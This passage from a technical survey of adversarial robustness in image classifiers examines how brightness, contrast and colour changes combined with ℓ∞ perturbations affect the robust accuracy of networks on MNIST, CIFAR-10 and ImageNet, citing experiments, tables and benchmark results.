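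### Comparing whole datasets

They also measured how far each test set as a whole differs from its training set. They projected the features into a space of few dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and smoothed the points into two densities, p_train and p_test. They then estimated the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the densities are identical:

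$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\int p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\,dx$$

The figures are averages over the ten categories. The fourth column gives the average straight-line distance between test and training features, adjusted for the number and spread of the features.

| Dataset | Divergence, adversarially trained features | Divergence, normally trained features | Average feature distance | Attack success rate |
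|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.046 | 0.058 | 0.423 | 6.4% |
| MNIST | 0.119 | 0.095 | 0.399 | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.672 | 37.9% |

The divergence rises with the success rate across the three datasets, but two unrelated quantities would rank three datasets in the same order one time in six by chance. The average feature distance ranks clothing and digits in the opposite order.

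The success rates for digits and clothing aren't comparable either, because the attacker's limits differed. Ding and colleagues, however, used the digit settings to train and attack on both datasets. Robust accuracy was 95.1% on digits and 65.3% on clothing, which correspond to attack success rates of about 4% and 20%. So with equal limits, clothing is much harder to defend than digits, even though its divergence is smaller.

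There are also problems with the estimate itself. For CIFAR-10 it is four times as large with one network's features as with the other's, so much of it must come from the network rather than the pictures. CIFAR-10's test pictures are also a random selection, so the true divergence should be close to zero. And the formula gives most weight to regions where training pictures are common and test pictures rare, whereas a blind spot is a region with a test picture and few training pictures. The estimate is therefore, as Zhang and colleagues say, only a rough characterisation.

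### The transformed digits hardly move

In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues calculated D for transformed pictures of digits (α = 0.7, β = 0) and clothing (α = 0.9, β = 0). In both cases, the distribution of distances was almost the same as for the unaltered pictures. But under the scaled threshold, the attack success rate rose from 9.7% to 82.45% on the digits and from 6.4% to 19.15% on the clothing.

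Zhang and colleagues conclude that a defender can't reliably detect the attack by checking this distance. The result also undermines their explanation, because if distance in feature space caused the failures, transformed digits should be about as robust as unaltered digits at the same distance, but they are far less robust. The transformed digits also don't fit the definition of a blind spot as a place far from the training data in feature space.

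We would expect the features to stay nearly the same. The network labels the transformed digits as accurately as the originals, so its late layers must respond to both in much the same way. In the contest network, the thresholding filters output zero for a background of 0.15, just as they do for black, so a distance calculated from that network's features would not reflect the change that makes the attack work.

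In pixel space, the same transformation is large. It moves every black or white pixel by 0.15, which adds up to a straight-line distance of about 4.2 over 784 pixels. The gap between neighbouring categories of MNIST digits is only about 7.3, by a measure that Ding and colleagues use.

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, prove a result that connects pixel distance to robustness. Let Rob(f, 𝒟) be the average distance from a picture in the source 𝒟 to the nearest image that classifier f gets wrong. For two sources with the same mix of categories,

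$$\left|\,\mathrm{Rob}(f,\mathcal{D}')-\mathrm{Rob}(f,\mathcal{D})\,\right|\;\le\;W(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}')$$

Here W is the conditional Wasserstein distance. Each picture from one source is paired with a picture of the same category from the other, with the pairs chosen to make the average distance within them as small as possible. W is that average over all categories.

Pairing each digit with its own transformed version (α = 0.9, β = 0) shows that W is at most 0.05 in ℓ∞ distance. The average distance to an adversarial example can therefore fall by up to 0.05. For the three digits that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, adversarial examples lie about 0.32 to 0.33 from the original. If those digits are typical, a fall of 0.05 would reduce the distance to about 0.27 or 0.28. That is below the full threshold of 0.30 but not below the scaled threshold of 0.27, which fits the success rates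 of 75.2% and 15.2%. So a small displacement in pixel space can explain these results without considering how many training pictures lie nearby.

The Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues suggest a substitute. They train a network to tell two sets of pictures apart while an attacker alters the pictures to cause mistakes. The larger the changes the network can withstand, the further apart the sets are. This measure would easily detect the brighter background. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, the background rises from 0 to 0.30, and a rule that uses only the background would withstand any change below 0.15. The usual score for image quality failed to predict how much artificial pictures from different generators would help robust training, but the substitute ranked the generators correctly.

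### Retraining on the altered pictures

Zhang and colleagues trained their networks on ordinary digits and attacked altered ones. Ding and colleagues altered the training and test digits in the same way, which removed this mismatch. Any loss of robustness that remains after retraining must occur because the altered digits are inherently harder to defend.

The table shows the two experiments side by side, with ε fixed at 0.3 even at lower contrast. The scale factor is α, and β = 0.

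| Training digits | Attacked digits | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (Zhang and colleagues) | Unaltered | 88.7% |
| Unaltered (Zhang and colleagues) | α = 0.9 | 24.4% |
| Unaltered (Zhang and colleagues) | α = 0.8 | 5.1% |
| Unaltered (Ding and colleagues) | Unaltered | 95.1% |
| α = 0.93 (Ding and colleagues) | α = 0.93 | 94.9% |
| Pure black and white, α = 0.79 (Ding and colleagues) | Same | 98.5% |

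At these contrasts, retraining removes nearly all of the loss. The mismatch between training and test brightness is therefore the main cause, and low contrast itself matters very little. For example, a black and white digit with α = 0.79 has its background at about 0.105 and its strokes at about 0.895. An attacker can bring these to 0.405 and 0.595, which a cut-off at 0.5 still separates. A network trained on such digits can learn that cut-off, but one with a cut-off at 0.3 would classify a background of 0.405 as a stroke.

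The comparison is imperfect because Ding and colleagues used 40 steps of PGD, which can overstate robustness, and didn't attack their original network with scaled digits or try any brightness offset. However, they also used Wong and Kolter's training method to prove robustness at ε = 0.3 for 97% of the black and white test digits at full contrast. On ordinary MNIST, the same method gave proofs for 62.3% of the digits. Weak attacks therefore don't explain the high robustness on black and white digits.

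Other alterations reduce robustness even after retraining. Ding and colleagues blurred the edges of the digits' strokes by averaging each pixel with its neighbours and keeping the brighter of the old and new values. With the widest blur, a retrained network still classified 97.9% of clean digits correctly, but its robust accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 95.1% on unaltered digits.

They also changed CIFAR-10 by saturation, which pushes pixel values away from mid-grey:

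$$\hat{x}=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac{1}{2}$$

At p = 2 the image doesn't change. Higher values of p push every pixel towards 0 or 1, and lower values pull it towards 0.5. A pixel at 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16. New networks were trained for each value of p and attacked with ε = 8/255.

| Saturation p | Clean accuracy, normal training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
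|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (unaltered) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| ∞ (every value 0 or 1) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Robust accuracy nearly doubles between p = 2 and p = 16, while a normally trained network loses only about two percentage points of clean accuracy. The training and test images match at every value of p, so a mismatch between them can't explain these changes.

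Part of the gain comes from holding ε fixed while the contrast rises. Two neighbouring pixels at 0.45 and 0.55 differ by 0.10, and an attacker who can move each by 0.031 can remove 63% of that difference. At p = 4 they differ by 0.32, and the attacker can remove only 20%. At p = 1 they differ by 0.01, which the attacker can erase completely. Saturating ordinary photographs doesn't defend them, though, because an attacker who changes a photograph before it is saturated can push a pixel near 0.5 to either side of 0.5.

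Gamma correction, which cameras and editing software use to adjust exposure, has a similar effect. It replaces each pixel x with x^γ, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.66 at γ = 0.6 and 0.38 at γ = 1.4. Ding and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at five values of γ in this range. Clean accuracy hardly changed after normal training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied considerably after adversarial training. The same training method could therefore seem much more effective on one dataset than on another that shows the same scenes at a different exposure.

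Changing a dataset can make it harder to classify but easier to train a robust classifier on. When Ding and colleagues reduced the Fashion-MNIST pictures to outlines, accuracy under normal training fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, while robust accuracy rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

None of the properties tested predicted these results on its own. The distance between categories came closest, since classifiers trained on datasets with wider gaps tended to be more robust. But when different versions of MNIST were scaled to have the same gap of 7.12, robust accuracy was still 91.3% for blurred digits, 94.6% for ordinary ones and 98.6% for black and white ones. The proportion of intermediate greys seems to matter separately, perhaps because a small change can push a pixel across a fixed cut-off if it starts close to it.

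### What more training data achieves

The coverage argument has better support for colour photographs. The largest network that Ding and colleagues trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 withstood the attack on 90.3% of its training pictures but only 43.2% of test pictures. On MNIST, the figures were 99.3% and 95.1%. When the researchers varied the size of the training set, robustness on test digits levelled off at 27,000 digits, while on CIFAR-10 it was still rising with the full set. More ordinary digits would therefore add little to an MNIST network's robustness, and since they would all have black backgrounds, there is no reason to expect them to help with grey backgrounds.

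Researchers have since extended CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures with artificial ones from generative models. Sehwag and colleagues gained up to 7.5 points of robust accuracy this way, with the largest gains from diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise step by step. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists accuracies under AutoAttack of 55.3% with no artificial pictures, 63.4% with 1 million, 67.3% with 20 million and 70.7% with 50 million. The networks and the length of training also differ, so the gains can't all be attributed to the extra pictures. For one network design that appears twice in the list, increasing the artificial pictures from 1 million to 20 million and training six times as long added about 4 points.

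The diffusion model in this method was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the gain required no new photographs. This fits the idea that the gaps between training pictures matter. But adversarial training also tends to overfit, meaning that robustness on test pictures falls as training continues, and more pictures may help simply by preventing this. Huang and colleagues doubt that better image quality is the main reason artificial pictures help. They also raised robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% without adding any pictures, by training the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features.

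Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated the limit of this progress. They trained networks of eight sizes on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula that predicts the loss from network size, number of pictures and picture quality. Their best network, the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench, reached 74% robust accuracy. According to the formula, robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

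Perfect coverage may not be the right target, though. In a small test by Bartoldson and colleagues, people also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like its original category. Zhang and colleagues were right that photographs would remain hard to defend, but part of the remaining gap comes from attacks that change what a picture shows.

Evidence from much larger collections is less direct. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. A tenfold increase in data was associated with an attack success rate about 3 points lower, and a tenfold increase in network size with a rate about 13 points lower. Most of these networks had no adversarial training, and the attacks were visible alterations, such as coloured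 masks and changes of artistic style, with no ℓ∞ limit. In a smaller experiment closer to the contrast problem, networks given extra training on pictures overlaid with geometric masks coped better with new arrangements of the masks but not with new colours. As with the digits, robustness carried over more readily to new shapes than to new pixel values.

### Regions that are too large

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the cause in the network's categories instead of in the position of the test picture. They consider all the images that a network assigns to a category with more than 90% confidence, including images that look like noise to a person. To sample this region, they start from random noise and adjust it until the network is confident. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill, using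 the eigenvalues λ of their covariance matrix, which measure the spread in each direction:

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

This measure of dimension equals m if the samples spread equally in m directions and not at all in the others. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any picture, so a small change is enough to move a picture into the wrong category. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises to the maximum.

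Salvatore and colleagues found that, across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the dimension was lower. This is again a correlation, and adversarial training could be changing both. The result also fits the coverage argument quite well, because if a network's training pictures occupy only a small part of the space, little stops its categories from spreading through the rest.

The dimension of a category's region can't explain the contrast effect by itself, because it is a property of the network and stays the same whichever picture the attacker starts from. The contest network resists most attacks on digits with a black background but hardly any on the same digits with a grey one, so a full explanation must include what differs between those two starting points.

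## Searching for the worst brightness and contrast by gradient

Zhang and colleagues picked their constants by hand and applied the same pair to every picture. That suits digits, which nearly all have white strokes on a black background. Photographs vary much more, and a change that ruins a dark one may hardly affect a pale one. Later attacks therefore use the network's gradient to search for a separate pair for each picture.

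Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, combined up to six kinds of change in one attack: hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and an ordinary ℓ∞ perturbation. For a pixel x between 0 and 1, the brightness and contrast changes are

$$x \to \mathrm{clip}(x+b),\quad -0.2\le b\le 0.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x \to \mathrm{clip}(cx),\quad 0.7\le c\le 1.3$$

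where "clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

Changing the contrast and then the brightness gives cx + b before clipping, which is the scale-and-shift formula with c = α and b = (1 − α)/2 + β. The ranges include every setting that Zhang and colleagues tried on digits except the harshest (α = 0.7 and β = 0.15), which needs b = 0.30. They also include darker and higher-contrast images, which Zhang and colleagues didn't try.

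This attack differs from the blind-spot attack in two important ways. First, Zhang and colleagues checked that the network stayed accurate on the transformed pictures before attacking them. This attack doesn't require that, so the change of brightness or contrast may cause the error by itself. Here b alone can move a pixel by 0.2, more than six times the ε of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Second, the ℓ∞ step always uses the full ε, while the blind-spot attack reduces it for lower contrast.

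Clipping can also destroy information. With c = 0.7 and b = −0.2, every pixel below about 0.29 becomes black. This could remove the object from a dark photograph, so some of the attack's successes may be on images that a person would also misclassify.

### One brightness update

The search treats b like a single pixel in PGD. It starts from a random value in the allowed range and repeats

$$b^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[-0.2,\,0.2]}\left(b^{t}+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\right)$$

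Hsiung and colleagues set the step size η to 2.5 times the width of the range, divided by twice the number of steps. With ten steps, η is 2.5 × 0.4/20 = 0.05 for brightness and 2.5 × 0.6/20 = 0.075 for contrast.

Raising b brightens all pixels equally, so the slope of the loss with respect to b is the sum of the slopes for the individual pixels. Suppose three pixels have slopes of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2, and the rest have slopes of zero. The sum is positive (0.5), so b rises, say from 0.12 to 0.17. If the sum is still positive, the next step raises b to 0.22, and clipping reduces it to 0.20. A pixel that was 0.50 in the original picture goes from 0.62 to 0.67 to 0.70. A pixel that was 0.90 is already at 1 when b is 0.12. Slightly more brightness can't change it, so it adds nothing to the slope.

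Contrast works the same way, except that each pixel's slope is first multiplied by the pixel's original value, so dark pixels have little influence on c.

The example also shows why a large brightness change can do less damage than a small ℓ∞ perturbation. An ℓ∞ attack would brighten the first and third pixels and darken the second, so all three changes would raise the loss. A brightness change has to move all three pixels in the same direction, so their effects on the loss partly cancel.

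A fixed step of 0.05 is also fairly coarse. If the worst setting lies between two values of b that the search visits, the search can step back and forth across it. Restarting from another random value gives the search a different set of values to visit.

### Grid search or gradient search?

The obvious alternative is to try a fixed set of values for every parameter in every combination. With K values for each of N parameters, this takes Kᴺ trials per picture. Gradient search, adjusting one parameter at a time, takes about N × T × R steps, where T is the number of steps per parameter and R is the number of random starts. Hsiung and colleagues used T = 10 and R = 5 in their comparison, which gives these costs for a grid with ten values per parameter:

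| Parameters | Grid trials (10ᴺ) | Gradient steps (N × 10 × 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 150 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 250 |

Their test applied the five changes other than ℓ∞ in one fixed order. The gradient search fooled the networks more often than the grid search did and needed far less computation.

For brightness and contrast alone, however, gradient search has no clear advantage. The two methods need equal computation at N = 2, and a grid trial takes less computation than a gradient step because it only runs the network forwards. A grid also can't get stuck at a local maximum. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that grid search found more adversarial rotations and translations than gradient methods. Those changes have three parameters, and a finer grid of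 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly further. Even a coarse grid is usually too slow during training. For such cases, *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) describes a faster substitute that tries k random settings and keeps the worst.

An attack needs gradients once it includes an ℓ∞ perturbation, which has 3,072 values on a CIFAR-10 image. A researcher could still try 100 combinations of brightness and contrast, running PGD at each one. At ten steps per run, this would take 1,000 steps per image, which is practical for a careful evaluation.

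### Brightness, contrast and ℓ∞ together

Hsiung and colleagues tested networks from several training methods on CIFAR-10. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, balances accuracy on clean pictures against giving the same answer on clean and attacked ones. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) disturbs the network's weights as well as the pictures during training, and friendly adversarial training uses milder adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of all test pictures. The ℓ∞ column shows accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255.

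| Training | Clean | Brightness only | Contrast only | ℓ∞ only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 92.1 | 93.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mądry-type | 87.0 | 77.0 | 79.9 | 53.5 | 19.1 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 69.7 | 70.7 | 55.8 | 10.1 |
| AWP | 85.4 | 68.3 | 70.8 | 59.4 | 11.1 |
| Friendly | 88.1 | 73.1 | 76.5 | 54.7 | 12.8 |

Changing brightness alone lowers accuracy by 3 points for the ordinary network and by 10 to 17 points for the adversarially trained ones. Mu and Gilmer saw the same pattern on brightened digits. The ordinary network also does better when the attack uses all five changes other than ℓ∞ and learns their order, keeping 44.2% accuracy compared with 21.3% for the Mądry-type network of the same design.

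The combined attack does much more damage than any part of it, partly because it succeeds on pictures that withstand each part alone. Against the Mądry-type network, brightness alone succeeds on 11.7% of the correctly classified pictures, contrast alone on 8.4%, and AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD, on 43.4%. If these groups did not overlap, they would total 63.5%. The combined attack succeeds on 78.0%, so at least 14.5% of the pictures withstood every single attack but not the combination. The same calculation gives about 15% for both TRADES and AWP.

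These pictures are the closest match on colour photographs to what Zhang and colleagues found on digits, but the combined change in brightness and contrast might fool the network on some of them without any ℓ∞ perturbation. Using the full ε also makes the network's task harder whenever the search lowers the contrast. To isolate the loss of ℓ∞ robustness, a researcher would have to keep only the settings where the network still classifies the picture correctly, then attack with ε reduced in proportion to the contrast.

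Results on two other datasets support the same conclusion, but less strongly. On SVHN, a collection of colour photographs of house numbers, a TRADES network falls from 90.3% clean accuracy to 44.2% under AutoAttack and 21.2% under the combined attack. On ImageNet, with ε = 4/255, a Mądry-type network falls from 62.4% to 28.9% and 16.2%, respectively. The success rates of the single attacks on that network add up to 79.0%, more than the combined attack's 74.0%, so the calculation can't show any interaction. There may still be one, because the single attacks probably fool some of the same images.

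The ranking of the CIFAR-10 networks changes too. AWP is the most accurate under the ℓ∞ attack alone, but the Mądry-type network, which is the least accurate of the four under that attack, is the most accurate under the combination. Size and design may explain some of this, since the Mądry-type network is a ResNet-50 and the other three are WideResNet-34s. Hsiung and colleagues also ranked the top ten CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench twice, by resistance to AutoAttack and by resistance to composite attacks. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.36 when the composite attack applied its changes in a random order and 0.38 when it used a learned order.

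All these robust accuracies are upper bounds, because the attack can miss adversarial examples. It normally adjusts one change, applies it, and moves on to the next. When Hsiung and colleagues adjusted all the changes at once, the success rate of the three-part attack on the Mądry-type network dropped from 78.0% to 57.9%. A perfect joint search would do at least as well as a step-by-step one, because it can reach all the same images. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that having more variables made the search harder. Since the joint search missed many adversarial examples known to exist, the step-by-step search probably misses some too.

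### The order of the changes

Brightening a picture and then perturbing it gives a different result from perturbing it and then brightening it. Hsiung and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet by pairing an ℓ∞ attack with one other change in each order. These are the success rates against the Mądry-type network:

| Other change | Applied before ℓ∞ | Applied after ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 64.6% |
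| Saturation | 52.4% | 49.1% |
| Rotation | 60.6% | 52.5% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 48.8% |

In every case, the attack works better when the ℓ∞ perturbation comes last, probably because the search can then fit the perturbation to the image the network receives. If the perturbation comes first, the search fits it to the original image, and the later brightness or contrast change may make it less effective. PGD alone succeeds on 46.3% of the images, and adding contrast afterwards raises that very little.

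Contrast has the largest gap, 9.4 points, and the counting rule may explain part of it. Changing the contrast last also rescales the perturbation. At c = 0.7, a perturbation of ε shrinks to 0.7ε, which is what the scaled threshold would allow. At c = 1.3 it grows to 1.3ε, so this order isn't always stricter. Applying contrast first leaves the attacker with the full ε. But rescaling can't be the main cause of the order effect, because rotation doesn't rescale the perturbation and still has a gap of about 8 points.

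An attacker could try all six orders of three changes, but six changes have 720 orders, so Hsiung and colleagues learn the order by gradient as well. They use a table of weights with one row for each position in the sequence and one column for each kind of change. A first row of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 means that the first step produces a blend of 60% brightened picture, 30% contrast-changed picture and 10% ℓ∞-perturbed picture. Later rows blend further changes in the same way. Because the final image depends smoothly on the weights, the method can use the gradient to find which weights to raise. After each update, it rescales the table so that every row and column adds up to 1, then assigns one change to each position. It repeats this for up to five rounds and stops early if the network makes a mistake.

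With all six changes applied on CIFAR-10, the Mądry-type network keeps 10.8% accuracy when their order is random and 3.7% when it is learned. On average, learning the order raised the attack's success rate by about 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet.

### More flexible colour changes

Brightness and contrast have one parameter each, but *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) had already searched by gradient over a much larger family of colour changes. Its attack, ReColorAdv, applies one function to the colour of every pixel, so pixels that share a colour still share one afterwards. It stores the function as a three-dimensional grid of colours, each with its replacement, and interpolates between them. The attack limits how far any colour can move and penalises moving similar colours in different directions.

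Laidlaw and Feizi cite the blind-spot attack as an earlier colour attack. They also prove that scaling a whole picture and then adding a small ℓ∞ perturbation can produce images that neither change can produce alone, and this result applies to the blind-spot attack. Suppose two pixels are both at 0.80, and the attacker can scale the picture by up to 20% and then move each pixel by up to 0.03. Scaling by 0.8 gives 0.64 and 0.64, and a perturbation can turn these into 0.67 and 0.64. An ℓ∞ attack limited to 0.03 can't produce that image because both pixels have moved too far from 0.80. Scaling alone can't produce it because scaling keeps equal pixels equal.

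On CIFAR-10, they tested a network trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and another trained with TRADES:

| Training | Clean | ReColorAdv only | ℓ∞ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 8.9% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 22.0% |

Adversarial training helps a lot against the ReColorAdv colour attack used alone, whereas it made networks more sensitive to brightness. The number of parameters each attack can adjust may explain the difference. ReColorAdv's colour grid has more than 16,000 points, while a CIFAR-10 picture has only 1,024 pixels. Despite its smoothness penalty, ReColorAdv can therefore probably make small, separate changes to many pixels, as a brightness change can't, much like the ℓ∞ attack that these networks learned to resist. Converting pictures to grey before classifying them didn't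 help, and an ordinary network trained that way kept just 4.1% accuracy under ReColorAdv.

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) offers a mathematical reason why resistance to pixel noise and resistance to colour changes can conflict. Let g be the gradient of the loss at a picture, and let u be a direction in which the network has to respond to tell categories apart. To resist small perturbations of any kind, g should be as short as possible, and the shortest g that still responds enough to u points along u. To ignore brightness as well, g must be at right angles to the direction that brightens all pixels equally. The shortest such g is longer, unless u is already at right angles to that direction. When perturbations are measured by straight-line distance, it is longer by a factor of 1/sin φ, where φ is the angle between u and the brightness direction. At 60 degrees, the increase is about 15%.

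The argument applies only to very small changes, and the proof doesn't cover ℓ∞ distance. The argument also suggests the conflict should be mild for brightness, which is one direction out of 3,072, unless the categories differ mainly in brightness. Still, it shows that training for the shortest gradient gives no particular reason to expect a network to ignore brightness.

Stronger colour attacks also tend to be easy to see. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested three on an adversarially trained ImageNet network and asked people to rate whether the pictures looked modified, from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). A simple shift of hue and saturation (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) made the network misclassify 14.2% of pictures and scored −1.06. Natural Color Fool, which recolours each part of the scene separately, succeeded on 92.2% but scored −1.69. Unaltered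 pictures scored about 0.9 to 1.0. People might rate a uniform brightness change as less obviously modified, because it looks like ordinary bad exposure, but this study didn't include one.

### Attacks without the gradient

All the gradient searches need access to the network's weights. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes two main options for an attacker who can only submit pictures and see the output. The attacker can prepare adversarial examples on a different network and hope they transfer, or query the target repeatedly, using either its scores or just its predicted labels.

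Colour changes transfer between networks to some extent. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) tests a hue and saturation attack, prepared on one ImageNet network, on four adversarially trained ones. Without any added ℓ∞ perturbation, the attack raised their error rates from 2.6–8.9% on unaltered pictures to 20.0–38.9%.

A ten-by-ten grid search over brightness and contrast needs only 100 queries and no gradient. Finding the ℓ∞ perturbation takes more queries. In a comparison in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025), Square Attack needed an average of 401 queries per picture to fool an ImageNet network 99.8% of the time. The paper's own method, which learns where to distort a picture, succeeded every time within 3,500 queries. An adversarially trained network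 would probably take more queries to fool. An attacker could first use the grid to find a brightness and contrast at which the network is least confident, then use the remaining queries to search for an ℓ∞ perturbation at that setting.

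## Robust accuracy on darkened, brightened and low-contrast photographs

Fog and bad exposure are usually milder than the brightness and contrast changes an attacker would choose for each photograph to fool the network. To measure robustness under conditions like fog and bad exposure, researchers alter the photographs in advance, in the same way for every network, and then run an ℓ∞ attack on the altered photographs. This is also closer to the digit experiment than a search for the worst changes would be, because the constants in that experiment didn't depend on the network.

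*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 networks this way. ("OOD" stands for out of distribution, meaning pictures from a different source than the training pictures.) Of these, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 8/255, and 56 on ImageNet with ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 4/255. Most of the others had straight-line (ℓ2) training on CIFAR-10. The study tested each network on its usual test pictures, four collections of new pictures, and 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, using the same attack ε in all of that network's tests.

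Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, describe the publicly available corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures as the full set of 10,000 test pictures at each strength. Three of the 15 corruptions (brightness, contrast and fog) mainly change brightness or contrast. None of the 15 simply darkens a picture, so the benchmark provides little evidence about accuracy on underexposed ones.

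### What the corruptions do to a pixel

The software package YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the corruption code. Its contrast corruption is

$$u'=\alpha u+(1-\alpha)m$$

where u is a pixel value from 0 to 1 and m is the photograph's average value in that colour channel. This is the scale-and-shift formula again, except that it blends each photograph with its own average colour instead of white or mid-grey. The scale factor α runs from 0.75 down to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.4 down to 0.05 on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues never went below 0.7, so only the mildest CIFAR-10 strength falls within their range.

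Fog adds a cloudy pattern and then rescales the picture:

$$u'=(u+cF)\,\frac{M}{M+c}$$

Here F is the density of the fog at that point, c sets the overall amount, and M is the brightest value in the photograph. When M is 1, the fog multiplies the original contrast by 1/(1 + c), which ranges from 0.83 to 0.40 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.40 to 0.25 on ImageNet. The fog pattern also adds its own light and dark patches.

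The brightness corruption raises the largest of a pixel's three colour values by a fixed amount and scales the other two to match. The amount ranges from 0.05 to 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.1 to 0.5 on ImageNet. A grey pixel gets lighter by that amount, so the difference between two grey pixels stays the same unless one of them reaches white.

### Falls in clean and robust accuracy

On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained networks fell by an average of 18 points across all the shifts. It fell by 32 points under contrast, 30 under fog and only about 4 under brightness. The brightness figure comes from a straight line that Li and colleagues fitted to the results. For each corruption, they plotted every network's accuracy on altered pictures against its accuracy on ordinary ones. For contrast on CIFAR-10, for example, the line is

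$$\text{robust accuracy at low contrast}\;\approx\;0.39\times\text{ordinary robust accuracy}-5.1$$

with both accuracies in percent. They fitted similar lines to clean accuracy. The table applies these lines to two typical networks, one for each dataset, and works out the attack success rate from the results.

| Photographs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
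| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 85% | 50% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 80% | 46% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 63% | 17% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 46% | 14% | 69% |
| ImageNet, unaltered | 73% | 50% | 32% |
| ImageNet, brightness | 68% | 42% | 38% |
| ImageNet, fog | 20% | 2% | 88% |
| ImageNet, contrast | 27% | 4% | 84% |

The published slopes are rounded, so some of these accuracies could be off by up to 4 points. Individual networks also deviate from the lines, especially in clean accuracy at low contrast. The CIFAR-10 example loses 36 points at low contrast, more than the average of 32, because it starts from a higher robust accuracy than average.

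The CIFAR-10 brightness corruption adds 0.16 to pixel values on average, yet it barely changes the attack's success rate. On digits, a mild contrast cut with an offset of only 0.05 let the attack succeed on most pictures. A likely reason for the difference is that the backgrounds of photographs vary widely in brightness, so a network trained on them can't rely on a fixed cut-off just above black. Brightness changes do more harm when an attacker picks the worst value for each photograph, as in the tests by Hsiung and colleagues.

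Low contrast does much more harm, but it doesn't reproduce the digit result either, because clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 39 points, slightly more than robust accuracy. Much of the lost robustness therefore comes from images the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. Robust accuracy would have dropped from 50% to 27% even if the attack's success rate had stayed at 41%. The increase in that rate accounts for the remaining 13 points.

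The fog result is closer to the digit result. The CIFAR-10 network loses 33 points of robust accuracy in fog, about 13 from ordinary errors and about 20 from the attack's higher success rate. But even without an attack, it misclassifies more than a third of foggy photographs, while the digit network still classifies 98% of grey digits correctly.

These lines average all five strengths, including pictures with almost no contrast, so they could hide a closer match. At the mildest contrast setting, clean accuracy might hold up while robustness drops.

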